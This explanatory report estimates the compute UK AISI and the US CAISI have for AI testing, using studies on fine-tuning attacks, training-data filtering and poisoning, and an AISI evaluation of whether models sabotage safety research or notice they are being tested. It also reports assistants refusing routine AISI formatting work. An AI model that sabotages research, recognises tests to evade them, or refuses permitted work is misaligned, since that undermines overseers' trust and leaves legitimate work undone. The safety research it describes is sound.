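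Compute is a smaller problem. At $2 per GPU hour, a million dollars buys 500,000 hours, or roughly four days on all of Isambard-AI's chips, which number about 5,400. AISI could pay for that from its yearly funding, but it would take up nearly a tenth of its US counterpart's budget.

### Fitting a large model into memory

Before testers can train a model, they have to fit it into the chips' memory. Each chip in Isambard-AI holds 96 gigabytes, so the trillion-weight model from earlier, at one byte (8 bits) per weight, fits on 11 of them, compared with 13 H100s.

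Training needs far more memory because the chips store several numbers for every weight. In a common set-up, the weight and its gradient, which records how a small change in the weight would affect the model's errors, take two bytes each. The optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights, needs another 12 bytes: four for a more precise copy of the weight and eight for two running averages of past gradients. The total is 16 bytes per weight, so a model with a trillion weights needs 16 terabytes, enough to fill 167 chips.

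Testers can avoid most of this memory use by freezing the original weights and training a small number of added ones. For a trillion-parameter model, adding 0.1% means training a billion weights, which take up 16 gigabytes at 16 bytes each. Training only the added weights is often enough to change how a model behaves, but teaching it a large body of new knowledge may take full fine-tuning.

Moonshot AI's newer model, Kimi K3, is a real example. According to Forkast, it has 2.8 trillion weights and is a download of about 1.56 terabytes, or between four and five bits per weight. The table compares it with the trillion-weight model.

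| Task | Model with a trillion weights | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Holding the model | 1 TB, 11 chips | 1.56 TB, 17 chips |
| Training added weights (0.1% of the total) | 1.02 TB, 11 chips | 1.6 TB, 17 chips |
| Full fine-tuning | 16 TB, 167 chips | 45 TB, 467 chips |

These are minimums, since the chips must also store intermediate results as they process text. A tester who trains added weights on the trillion-weight model would more likely use 16 chips than 11. Storing some of the numbers at lower precision would reduce the largest figures. Full fine-tuning of Kimi K3 would still occupy nearly a tenth of Isambard-AI. Training added weights takes only a few servers, which any of the larger testing bodies could rent.

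### How long training takes

Training a model with 7 billion weights on 500 billion tokens of text takes 2.1 × 10²² operations, at six operations per weight per token. The time this takes depends on the chips' actual speed, which developers seldom publish.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports how fast its H100 chips ran during training. Each averaged 558 trillion operations per second, compared with a theoretical maximum of 989 trillion at the precision used. Some of those operations repeated earlier calculations to save memory, which raised the total from 6 to 8.32 operations per weight per token. Not counting the repeated work, each chip performed about 400 trillion useful operations per second, or 40% of the theoretical maximum.

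At that speed, the 7-billion-weight model takes about 14,600 GPU hours to train. The actual runs in *Deep Ignorance*, which trained 6.9-billion-weight models on 550 billion tokens, took about 15,600 GPU hours each, or five days on 128 chips. Renting the chips for one such run would cost about $31,000.

The same speed gives the time that larger runs would take if they had all of Isambard-AI to themselves.

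| Training run | Operations | Time on all of Isambard-AI |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights, 500 billion tokens | 2.1 × 10²² | Under 3 hours |
| GPT-4 (released in 2023) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Under 4 months |
| Grok 4 (released in 2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | About 7 years |
| Five times Grok 4 | 2.5 × 10²⁷ | About 37 years |

The GPT-4 figure is a rough estimate by Epoch AI. In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, but developers have become secretive about such figures, and there have probably been larger runs since. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020. The last row estimates the 2026 figure by applying one year of that growth to Grok 4, and the real figure could easily be two or three times higher or lower.

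These times are also uncertain. A research group that trained almost the same small model on Isambard needed about 20,000 GPU hours, over a quarter more than O'Brien and colleagues. At that speed, the Grok 4 run would take Isambard more than nine years. Using 8-bit numbers might cut the time by up to half. Either way, training a leading model would be impractical on a public supercomputer that thousands of other researchers also use. Colossus 2, the largest known data centre, belongs to xAI's successor, SpaceXAI. It has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s and could repeat the Grok 4 run in about ten days.

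The longest fine-tuning attack in *Deep Ignorance* used 305 million tokens. On a model with a trillion weights that uses all of them for every token, the same attack would take about 1,300 GPU hours, or less than eight hours on the 167 chips needed to hold the model. Many large models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, which reduces the arithmetic but not the memory required. Reinforcement learning takes more compute because the model has to generate many attempts to learn from.

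### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

In *Deep Ignorance*, a joint study by AISI and the non-profit research group EleutherAI, O'Brien and colleagues asked whether a model would be harder to corrupt if it had never read dangerous material. Developers usually add safeguards after the main training, when the model has already learned whatever was in its training text, and a little fine-tuning brings the dangerous knowledge back. Several hundred training steps or fewer had been enough to defeat earlier methods.

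To answer this, they trained several models from scratch that differed mainly in their training text, because nobody can remove a document from a model that has already been trained. A program searched the text for 6,178 technical terms linked to biological threats. In the strictest version, it dropped every document that contained at least two of them, which removed 8–9% of all documents. In other versions, a small language model rechecked some of the suspect documents and restored the harmless ones. Even the most compute-intensive filtering added less than 1% to the compute of a training run.

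The researchers tested the models on a public multiple-choice biology test that serves as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original test, so they dropped the questions that three other models had all answered correctly from the answer choices alone. On the remaining 868 questions, the ordinary model scored 43% and the filtered models scored 34–35%, compared with 25% for guessing. The filtered models did as well as the ordinary one on subjects other than biology.

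The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on biology texts. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training.

That is a large improvement, but it does little to raise the attacker's compute costs. The attacks took about 17 hours on two H200 chips, a successor to the H100. By the arithmetic above, one run should take about four and a half hours on two chips, so the 17 hours probably covers all four runs the team made. If so, one attack cost less than $20 in compute, compared with $31,000 to train the model. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run 100 steps can run thousands more. They think the attacker's main difficulty is finding good text to train on. The collection they used cost its makers more than $200,000, including its tests, and a truly dangerous one might be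 much harder to assemble.

However well it resisted fine-tuning, a filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. Adding a second type of safeguard prevented this, but none of the defences withstood fine-tuning combined with dangerous information in the prompt.

The study's training runs took place under a commercial contract worth $476,000, and a cloud company donated the chips for developing the filters. The attacks needed less compute than the training and ran on the Isambard cluster, a public supercomputer used by AISI.

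*A Few Steps Further* (2026) examines why defences against malicious fine-tuning erode as the fine-tuning continues. *DETER* (2026) describes another way to build resistance into a model during its main training.

### Do stories about bad AI make AI behave badly?

Training text contains many stories about machines that deceive people or refuse to be switched off. A model that learns from these stories how an AI is supposed to act could behave worse. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Isambard. Three of its six authors work at Geodesic Research, a small British group, and one works at AISI.

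The team compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters each. The first was trained on ordinary web text, and the second on text from which a filter had removed most discussion of AI. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus invented articles, stories and papers, which made up about 1% of the total. The invented documents showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and behaving well for the other. Each full training run took about 20,000 GPU hours. The team avoided most of the computing time for the first model by reusing one from *Deep Ignorance*.

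The researchers then tested the models on 4,174 short scenarios, telling each model that it was an AI assistant and asking it to choose between a good and a bad action. They had based the invented texts on 2,671 of the scenarios and held out the other 1,503 to see whether the effect would spread to new situations. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action.

| Training text | Scenarios the invented texts covered | Other scenarios |
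|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra texts about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra texts about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large effect that carried over to scenarios the texts had not covered. The evidence on bad examples is more mixed. Adding them raised the rate by six points on the covered scenarios and not at all on the others. After all four models had received the same further chat and safety training, the one with extra bad examples did better than the ordinary one. The second model improved when the researchers removed ordinary discussion of AI, which is stronger evidence that such discussion does harm. The University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* gives a simpler account, in which bad role models produced bad behaviour and good ones produced good behaviour.

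The benefit of good examples persisted after the further training. When the researchers also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the bad action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model with good examples.

The team had too little compute to train each model more than once, so it could not measure how much the results would vary between identical runs. It also had to choose between a few larger models and many small ones, and chose the small ones so that it could try more kinds of training text.

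One of its findings could greatly reduce the computing power that later studies need. In another version, the good examples came only at the very end, in an extra billion tokens of training. After the chat and safety training, that model chose the bad action 15% of the time, compared with 13% for the model trained on good examples throughout. Those last billion tokens take only 30 to 40 GPU hours for a model of this size, so a researcher can test many variations on one finished model without using 20,000 GPU hours for each.

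### Whether small-model results carry over

Critics can fairly object that we can learn little from a 7-billion-weight model about one trained with thousands of times as much compute. Tice and colleagues' models were roughly as good as Llama 2, a Meta model from 2023. They could not use tools or reason at length, and they were too weak to show some of the behaviour that worries safety researchers most, such as pretending to share their developers' aims during training. A model that picks the bad option in a two-choice question might also act differently when given a real task and the means to carry it out.

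OpenAI's experience with filtering seems to support the objection. OpenAI cut several sets of biology text in gpt-oss's training data by about half, yet the model did no worse at biology than a comparable OpenAI model without the cut. A larger model may be able to learn the same facts from fewer documents, and Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models need stricter filtering. But halving the amount of a text is a much weaker measure than removing it. Casper and colleagues add that developers rarely disclose enough about their filters for a close comparison, so either the difference in method or the difference in size could explain the result.

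*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports a direct test of the effect of model size. Researchers removed viral proteins from the training data of models that work with proteins instead of words. The models had between 35 million and 3 billion weights, and the larger ones tended to lose more of their ability with viral proteins. If language models behave the same way, filtering would become more effective as they grow.

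AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, used Isambard-AI to study another effect that did not fade with model size. Slipping about 250 malicious documents into the training text was enough to give models across a wide range of sizes a hidden weakness, according to the University of Bristol. Researchers had assumed that larger models would need proportionally more. The university also reports that OpenAI has used Geodesic's invented texts in its own experiments, so at least one leading developer thought the small-model result worth following up.

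Small models are good for finding out whether an effect occurs and in which direction, but to estimate how large it will be in a leading model, researchers need to run the same experiment at several scales. A model with ten times the weights normally gets about ten times the text as well, so training it takes about a hundred times the compute. Training one model with 70 billion weights on 5 trillion tokens would take about 1.5 million GPU hours, or 11 days on all of Isambard-AI, and a comparison needs at least two such models.

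The shortcut from *Alignment Pretraining*, which is to train a finished model further, may help here. For a model with a trillion weights, an extra billion tokens would take about 4,200 GPU hours, which a government laboratory has the capacity for. This would show whether examples added late in training change a large model's behaviour, but not how the model would have behaved if it had been trained on different text from the start.

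### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

The drawback of experimenting on open-weight models is that the best models are closed. In July 2026, AISI reported that open-weight models lag closed ones by four to seven months at hacking, based on two sets of tests.

On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 performed as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier. On the longer cyber ranges it did only as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the institute had found a lag of six to ten months.

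The lag is longer for some models. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks, but on the range The Last Ones it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months old and had never been among the best models at hacking. AISI gives less weight to the ranges because it has only a few of them. A model may also get stuck on a range because it loses track of a long task, rather than because it lacks hacking skill.

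A lag measured in months can also hide a large difference in ability when the leading models improve suddenly, as they did in April 2026 with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. AISI warned that its estimate did not predict whether open-weight models would match those jumps. Kimi K3, released that July, did not match them. UK AISI and CAISI tested it on 41 real flaws in the software Chrome uses to run web pages. It never managed to run code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, while the best closed models did so for an average of 20 flaws. On The Last Ones, it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best US models.

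Fine-tuning could make the lag shorter than it appears in these tests. AISI made no special effort to get the most out of the open-weight models, and says it probably underestimated them slightly. Refusals made little difference, since DeepSeek V4-Pro refused only occasionally and the testers got past those refusals by trying again. It is still unclear how much an attacker could improve the models through further training. Such training barely improved hacking ability in OpenAI's 2025 experiment, but that experiment used a much weaker model. Repeating it on Kimi K3 would be a good use of a government's chips.

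For the closed models in the same joint assessment, the two institutes had more access than the public, using versions with the system-level safeguards switched off. They describe no fine-tuning of those models, so it is unclear whether the developers would have allowed it. Switching off safeguards shows what a model can do as it stands, but an attacker who stole the weights could train it further. Attackers can also train a model without stealing its weights. Casper and colleagues note that several published attacks worked through the fine-tuning services that developers sell to customers. A tester can study that route only through such a service, on the developer's terms.

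## The UK institute's share of public supercomputers

Full fine-tuning of a large model, or training even a small one from scratch, can take more than a hundred chips at once. AISI is supposed to get chips on that scale from the AIRR, the UK's group of public AI supercomputers. The British government has promised the institute access to these machines since its founding, but the amount of access is not public.

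### From priority access to a guarantee

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) first promised the institute priority access to the AIRR in November 2023. The institute's founding paper, DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), explains that testing and research would depend on compute. Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Isambard AI Project Description* lists research on the risks of leading models, "particularly AI safety", among the purposes of the government grant for Isambard-AI, the largest AIRR machine. It also names the Frontier AI Taskforce, as AISI's predecessor was by then called, among the public bodies the machine should support.

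Under the grant, the machine's first phase of 168 chips was due by the end of March 2024 and the rest by the end of that September, with research on the full system starting in December. The first phase opened in May 2024, and the minister for AI named the institute among the beneficiaries, according to Computer Weekly's *Bristol goes live with UK AI supercomputer*. The full machine took its first real users in August 2025, eight months behind schedule.

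In the meantime, AISI had priority on a machine that then had 168 chips, about 3% of its current total. TechFinitive's *How the Isambard-AI supercomputer is being used* reports that almost 60 projects used around 100,000 GPU hours between January and early June 2025, about a sixth of what those chips could have supplied. It is unclear whether this count includes AISI's own work.

In 2024 the AI Safety Institute (AISI) said it had priority access to over £1.5 billion of compute. That sum covered both the AI Research Resource (AIRR) and a planned "exascale" supercomputer in Edinburgh, which was meant for traditional scientific computing as well as AI. That August the new Labour government shelved the £800 million Edinburgh machine and a £500 million expansion of the AIRR, because the previous government had not set aside the money. These two projects made up most of the compute AISI had cited.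 The cuts did not affect Isambard-AI, which cost £225 million.

DSIT revived both projects in another form in July 2025. Its *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) committed up to £750 million to a new supercomputer in Edinburgh, due in 2027, and over £1 billion to expanding the AIRR twentyfold by 2030. Most of the expansion is still to come, since DSIT expected yearly spending to pass £300 million only in 2029.

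The roadmap also turned priority access into guaranteed access. Its Action 5 gives AISI and the Sovereign AI Unit, which backs British AI companies, a "dedicated track" each on the AIRR. AISI is to use its capacity to evaluate models, red-team them and analyse the risks of the most advanced systems. It decides which projects get time, so its researchers do not have to compete with university scientists in the public calls. DSIT wrote that the institute needs reliable compute in "trusted environments", and ministers repeated the promise of dedicated access in a statement to the UK Parliament that month.

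However, Action 5 does not specify a number of chips, GPU hours or a percentage share. DSIT promised both bodies the sustained capacity they need, but did not say who would judge that need or whose work would have priority if demand exceeded capacity. These gaps would make it hard for AISI to show that the government had broken its promise.

In July 2026 the UK government broke up DSIT, the department that gave the guarantee, and moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, according to the government's *Machinery of Government changes*. Most outside users of Isambard-AI now apply through the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade and UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public research funder. The institute and the main body that allocates time on the machine therefore answer to different ministers. The government has not announced any change to the guarantee, but AISI may now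 have to negotiate with another department over computing time that its own department used to control.

Williams (2025), in *The Isambards*, put the University of Bristol's share of the machine at 5% and said that DSIT allocated most of the time, so AISI's share presumably comes out of the remaining 95%. The Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Applying for Access* lists the routes open to outsiders in late 2026, and none goes through AISI, which would make sense if the institute picks its own projects and takes no public applications.

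AISI has enough time on Isambard-AI to share some with other researchers. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), researchers at Geodesic, the group behind *Alignment Pretraining*, thank the institute for access to the machine and say the work would have been impossible without it. They also used credits from OpenAI and Anthropic to write training texts and grade results, so the project ran partly on those companies' servers.

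### How large the machine is

Isambard-AI has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, four in each of its 1,362 nodes. Each chip combines an ordinary processor with a GPU. According to the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer*, Isambard-AI was 11th in the world in November 2025 on the TOP500, the standard ranking of supercomputers.

The AIRR's other site, in Cambridge, is smaller. Its Dawn supercomputer has 1,024 Intel chips, according to the UK government, whose *AI Research Resource* page now lists a machine called Zenith there instead. AISI's guarantee covers the whole AIRR, but all the published AISI work described here that ran on the AIRR used Isambard.

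The government gives the machine's speed as 21 "AI exaFLOPS", or 21 quintillion (21 × 10¹⁸) calculations per second. That figure fits the most favourable way of counting, which uses 8-bit numbers and "sparsity". Chips multiply numbers faster when each number has fewer bits and is therefore less precise. Sparsity is a shortcut that can double the speed of Nvidia's chips, but it works only if half of a model's weights are zero and the zeros follow a set pattern, which is rarely the case.

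| What the count assumes | One chip (trillion operations per second) | Isambard-AI (exaflops) |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit numbers with sparsity | 3,958 | 21.6 |
| 8-bit numbers | 1,979 | 10.8 |
| 16-bit numbers, common in training | 989 | 5.4 |
| Useful work in an actual training run | 400 | 2.2 |
| 64-bit numbers, for traditional science | About 37 | 0.2 |

The fourth row uses the speed that O'Brien and colleagues reached in *Deep Ignorance* on H100 chips, which have nearly the same GPU as Isambard-AI's chips. A researcher who trains a model on Isambard-AI can expect about a tenth of the advertised speed. This gap is normal for such machines, and companies quote their data centres' speeds in the same way, but it makes exaflops a poor guide to what AISI can do, and GPU hours are more useful.

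DSIT's target for the AIRR in 2030 is 420 AI exaflops, and the choice of unit matters here too. Newer chips can also calculate with 4-bit numbers, which roughly doubles the headline figure again. If the government counted new chips that way, it could report a twentyfold increase when the capacity for 16-bit training had grown only about tenfold. In the same document, DSIT forecasts that demand for compute at the frontier of AI will grow 10,000-fold by the end of the decade, far more than even a true twentyfold increase in capacity.

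### What a share would give AISI

If all 5,448 of its chips ran all year without stopping, Isambard-AI would supply 47.7 million GPU hours. Repairs and gaps between jobs make the real total lower. Renting 47.7 million GPU hours at $2 each would cost $95 million, somewhat more than AISI's yearly funding.

Other users receive far smaller amounts. Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* describes two starter routes, one offering up to 10,000 GPU hours over three months and the other up to 20,000. For larger projects, UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity* offers between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU hours over six or twelve months. The largest award is about 3% of the machine's yearly GPU hours.

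The table shows what AISI would get from three possible shares. The amount of computing power each experiment needs comes from the earlier estimates for fine-tuning and training.

| | 1% share | 5% share | 10% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU hours a year | 477,000 | 2.4 million | 4.8 million |
| Chips in constant use | 54 | 272 | 545 |
| Rental value at $2 per GPU hour | $1 million | $4.8 million | $9.5 million |
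| Models with 7 billion weights trained from scratch (20,000 hours each) | 24 | 119 | 239 |
| Attacks with OpenAI's assumed budget of $1 million (500,000 hours each) | About 1 | Almost 5 | 9 or 10 |
| Models with 70 billion weights trained from scratch (1.5 million hours each) | None | 1 | 3 |

Each row assumes that AISI uses its whole share for that one kind of experiment. A 1% share would cover several studies the size of *Alignment Pretraining* every year, which is plenty for the small-model research AISI has published so far. Checking such results on two models with 70 billion weights would take a little over 6% of the machine for a year, and no share would be enough to train a leading model.

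Timing can matter as much as the yearly total. The Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Resource Management Model* sets out the principle that users should spread their allocation evenly over a project, because using a year's worth in one month would be unfair to others. AISI's work comes in bursts, for instance when a company releases a strong open-weight model. If AISI had a 5% share, full fine-tuning of Kimi K3 for ten days on the minimum of 467 chips would use less than 5% of its hours for the year, but 1.7 times as many chips as it could use at once if it spread those hours evenly.

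It is unclear how strictly the principle applies to a body that manages its own capacity. In the roadmap, DSIT said the AIRR should respond quickly to urgent needs, including "security scenarios". This might allow AISI to exceed its average for a while, which would delay other people's work.

By mid-2026 Isambard-AI had close to 4,000 users, and every call for time on it had drawn more applications than the machine could accommodate, according to the University of Bristol's *One year of Isambard-AI, the UK's fastest AI supercomputer*. One project on Alzheimer's disease received a million GPU hours. The Sovereign AI fund announced in *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) that it would double the computing time for the companies it supports. In three months, start-ups had asked it for more than 67 million GPU hours, 1.4 times what all of Isambard-AI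 can supply in a year. AISI's guarantee protects it from the ordinary queue, but Sovereign AI, the other body with a dedicated track, is growing, and the roadmap gives neither of them precedence.

If the AIRR grows twentyfold, the pressure should ease. A 5% share in 2030 would then equal all of today's Isambard-AI, or about half of it if the government measures new chips' performance at 4-bit precision.

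### What AISI has run on Isambard-AI

Two of the University of Bristol's ten user stories from the machine's first year are about AISI projects. One is the study with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute on planting malicious documents in training text, and the other is Geodesic's study of stories about good and bad AI. Both projects trained models from scratch, so they needed a large block of chips for days at a time but didn't need access to a closed model. A public supercomputer is very well suited to this kind of work and to fine-tuning attacks like those in *Deep Ignorance*.

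AI Tech Connect, a trade blog, goes further. It calls Isambard-AI the institute's "primary evaluation rig" and says the supercomputer frees AISI from using the servers of the companies whose models it tests. The blog's main evidence is an April 2026 AISI study on whether AI models would sabotage safety research. That study shows where the computing for such a test takes place.

### The sabotage study

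AI companies increasingly use their own models in research, including research on making later models safer. A model whose preferences conflict with a project's goal could deliberately do the work badly. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) looked for this behaviour in four models: OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an unreleased version of Claude Opus 4.5.

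They told each model that it was a research assistant inside an AI company and gave it a task. To construct the tasks, they varied four things:

- the aim of the research, such as making a model less inclined to preserve itself, or simply better at mathematics
- the activity, such as writing training examples or summarising experiments
- whether the model to be changed was the assistant itself or another one
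- whether the assistant worked alone or with a user

A second model, the evaluator, wrote the user's messages and made up the computer's response whenever the assistant tried to open a file or run a program. If the assistant refused or remarked that this looked like a test, the evaluator could go back to an earlier point and try another approach. The researchers always used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the evaluator, even when Sonnet 4.5 was also the model being tested. Another model then graded the transcripts for signs of sabotage.

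The grader flagged a few transcripts. Souly and colleagues read a sample of these and judged them all to be false alarms, so they confirmed no sabotage by any model. Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often openly refused to help, though, especially when the aim was to reduce a model's independence. The researchers treat the result as initial evidence only, because a model that sabotages work only when it is sure nobody will catch it could have passed.

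Such a model would have to tell tests from real work, so the researchers also measured how realistic their set-up was. They ran everyday coding tasks through it and asked the models to distinguish the transcripts from real records of AISI staff using Claude. The best model was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The sabotage scenarios were easier to recognise, partly because they involved more sensitive situations than everyday coding. When it could reason first, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 36% of these scenarios, compared with 17% for the early Opus 4.5.

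The four models under test and the evaluator model were all closed. AISI did not have their weights on its own machines, so both sides of every conversation must have run on servers operated by the developers or by a cloud company that hosts their models. Souly and colleagues do not mention Isambard-AI or any other supercomputer.

AISI's part of the work needed little computing power. Its software passed messages between the two models and stored the transcripts, which an ordinary server can do. The study did not need simulated computers, as a cyber range does. Grading is the one large task that might have run on public chips. Souly and colleagues do not name the model that did it, so it could have been an open-weight one.

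The developers' control over access also affected the results. Anthropic let AISI read its models' full reasoning, but AISI could not read GPT-5's. GPT-5 never mentioned in its visible answers that it might be in a test, and the researchers could not tell whether it had considered the possibility in its reasoning. The early version of Opus 4.5 was not available for one comparison, so they used the released version.

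Refusals by AI assistants also hindered the institute's everyday work. When a researcher asked Sonnet 4.5 to tidy the formatting of some scenario descriptions, it refused because the research involved deception. In another project, Sonnet 4.5 helped only after a researcher explained in writing why the work mattered, and an early version of Opus 4.5 refused even then. AISI could avoid such refusals by running an open-weight assistant on its own chips, but those chips would not have let it read GPT-5's reasoning.

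Isambard-AI was large enough to run the study, since three of its nodes can hold a model with a trillion weights. If the developers had been willing to hand over the weights, the public machine could have run both the tested model and the evaluator on a tiny fraction of its capacity.

### Whether it is the institute's main testing machine

The blog's account of the study is therefore wrong on the most important point, because AISI did depend on the developers' servers. It also wrongly names Sonnet 4.6 as the evaluator and gives no evidence that AISI has a "ring-fenced share" of the machine. That phrase fairly describes what DSIT promised in Action 5, but it doesn't specify how much AISI received.

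The AI Security Institute's 2026 *Software Engineer* advertisement is for a team that builds the institute's testing software and hosts open-weight models for evaluations and for studies with human participants. Applicants should have experience of building systems on Amazon's cloud or a similar service, which suggests that much of the testing software, and perhaps the open-weight models too, normally runs on rented commercial machines. The institute promises new staff "ample compute" but doesn't say where it comes from.

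Isambard-AI has also been less convenient for this kind of work. Testers want a model that stays running so they can query it at any time, while supercomputers are traditionally built for large jobs that run and finish. In mid-2026 the Bristol centre was still preparing a service that would keep models running for many users at once, which should make it easier to test open-weight models there.

AISI may already run some evaluations on Isambard-AI without publishing them, since DSIT listed evaluation first among the intended uses of the institute's capacity. But its known work on the machine is research that consists of training and fine-tuning models, and its known tests of leading closed models used the developers' servers.

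### Budget and staff

AISI's budget determines how much compute it can rent or buy beyond its share. The government promised in the founding paper to keep annual funding at the 2024–25 level until 2030, as long as the institute could show it still needed the money. In its annual accounts, DSIT (2026) put the institute's funding at £240 million for 2026–27 to 2029–30, an average of £60 million a year. This is slightly less than the £66 million AISI quotes, although the two figures may not cover the same costs. If funding stays flat, inflation will reduce what it buys, while tests require rapidly growing token budgets.

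Staff probably account for about a third of AISI's annual budget. Most offers for its engineering job are between £65,000 and £145,000 a year, plus a pension contribution. If AISI's roughly 200 employees cost £100,000 each on average, the total is £20 million. That would leave about £40 million a year for research grants, contractors, offices and compute. It is unclear how the institute divides this money or how much it spends on cloud computing.

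Some of AISI's compute comes from companies. The Alignment Project, which AISI launched in July 2025 to fund outside researchers, offers grants and computing time, including up to £5 million in credits from Amazon's cloud business. Those credits can pay for training and for running open-weight models.

On these figures, AISI could afford to replace a modest share of Isambard-AI from its budget of £60 million a year. Renting the equivalent of a 5% share would cost about £3.6 million a year. Buying the equivalent 272 chips would cost about £6.8 million at the university's valuation of around £25,000 each, excluding the building, networking and electricity. The public machine is more valuable for experiments that need a thousand chips for a week, because AISI could not sensibly buy that many and might struggle to rent them at short notice.

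A share of a supercomputer does little to reduce AISI's other large cost, the tokens used in testing closed models. At Anthropic's list prices, the billion-token test of Claude Fable 5.2 described earlier would cost nearly as much as renting 1% of Isambard-AI for a year, and AISI cannot use its GPU hours to cover that cost.

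## The US testing centre's budget and sources of compute

The US testing centre has no publicly known equivalent of AISI's guaranteed time on public supercomputers, and it has much less money for renting machines. Congress gave the centre up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, which ended on 30 September. It has not said how much of this it spends on compute, but budget documents and an outside estimate give a rough idea.

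### The money

The statement that accompanied the 2026 spending law, as quoted by Federal Budget IQ, which follows US government spending, set aside at least $55 million for NIST's work on AI research and measurement, including up to $10 million for the centre. The centre had received $10 million in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

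The centre also had a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances technology projects in federal agencies. The loan covered fiscal 2025 and 2026, so the centre had about $15 million in 2026. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that analysed the centre's budget in May 2026, notes that the loan was for building evaluation tools and testing models and their safeguards. The centre could presumably spend it on compute.

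AISI's £66 million (about $88 million) is between eight and nine times the US centre's $10 million. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* also counted the loan and put the ratio at almost six. Transformer reported that AISI had more than three times as many staff, which would give the US centre about 65 people at most. IFP calculated that the US would have to spend $850 million a year to match the British effort as a share of total government spending.

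NIST asked for $27 million for the centre in its 2027 budget submission, an $11 million base plus a $16 million increase. The same submission would cut NIST's quantum research by 32% and its biotechnology research by 35%, so the administration gave AI testing some priority. But it settled on the $27 million before the release of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which made large-scale automated hacking a much more pressing concern.

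Congress has not approved the increase. The House Appropriations Committee passed its Commerce Department spending bill in May, and the committee's Democrats put NIST's research funding in that bill at $4 million below the request. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own version on 12 November. The committee Republicans' summary of that version, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST but no figure for the centre.

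Neither bill has become law. A stopgap keeps federal agencies funded at existing levels until 11 December, according to *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026), and one senator on the appropriations committee expected another to last until February or March. *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) reports that Senate leaders were still working on that second stopgap on 3 December. At existing levels, the centre gets $10 million a year. The loan covered only 2025 and 2026, so unless NIST has found money elsewhere, the centre now has a third less to spend than it had last year.

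### What the increase would pay for

NIST's submission breaks the $16 million increase down by type of spending.

| Type of spending | Increase (millions) |
|---|---|
| Salaries and benefits | $5.1 |
| Research and development contracts | $3.0 |
| Services from outside the government | $2.1 |
| Communications, utilities and miscellaneous charges | $1.9 |
| Equipment | $1.8 |
| Everything else | $2.1 |

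The budget has no separate line for compute. Rented servers, tokens and purchased chips would most likely come under services, miscellaneous charges or equipment. These three lines total $5.9 million, but they also have to cover ordinary costs such as laptops and office systems, so the new money for compute is probably well below that.

The increase would add 34 posts, including specialists in AI evaluation and offensive hacking. NIST budgeted for only 25 full-time salaries in the first year, because hiring takes time. It planned to spend $11 million of the increase on rapid testing of American and foreign models and $5 million on research and published evaluations. With the increase, NIST aimed to publish eight reports on leading models in 2027 and 12 a year from 2029, compared with four in 2027 and five a year from 2029 without it.

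These targets are modest for a centre that had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. Most of its testing evidently never leads to a public report, so the number of reports is a poor measure of how much compute the centre needs.

### The Institute for Progress estimate

IFP worked out what the centre would need by listing the duties it was given in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 and in the commerce secretary's announcement of the renamed centre, then estimating how many people each duty would take. It also spoke to people at leading evaluation organisations and compared its staffing figures with those of bodies such as AISI. It priced each post at about $350,000 a year, which is a salary of $195,200, near the top of the ordinary federal scale, multiplied by 1.8 to cover benefits and running costs.

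A "limited" centre, with a budget of $26 million a year, could run basic tests on new American and foreign models for the most serious risks, such as hacking and chemical or biological weapons. An "equipped" centre, with $84 million, could carry out all its duties, test more often and work closely with the intelligence agencies. The largest part of the $84 million, $24.6 million, would go to developing tests and standards, and $13.7 million would go to monitoring the field and running the tests.

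IFP set the compute budget at 8% of a base made up of staff costs plus 10% for overheads. It added another 10% of the base for contracts and grants, so the total is 118% of the base. For the equipped centre, the base is $84 million divided by 1.18, or $71.2 million, and 8% of that is $5.7 million. The same calculation gives the limited centre about $1.8 million for compute. If the present centre divided its $10 million in the same way, it would have about $680,000 for compute.

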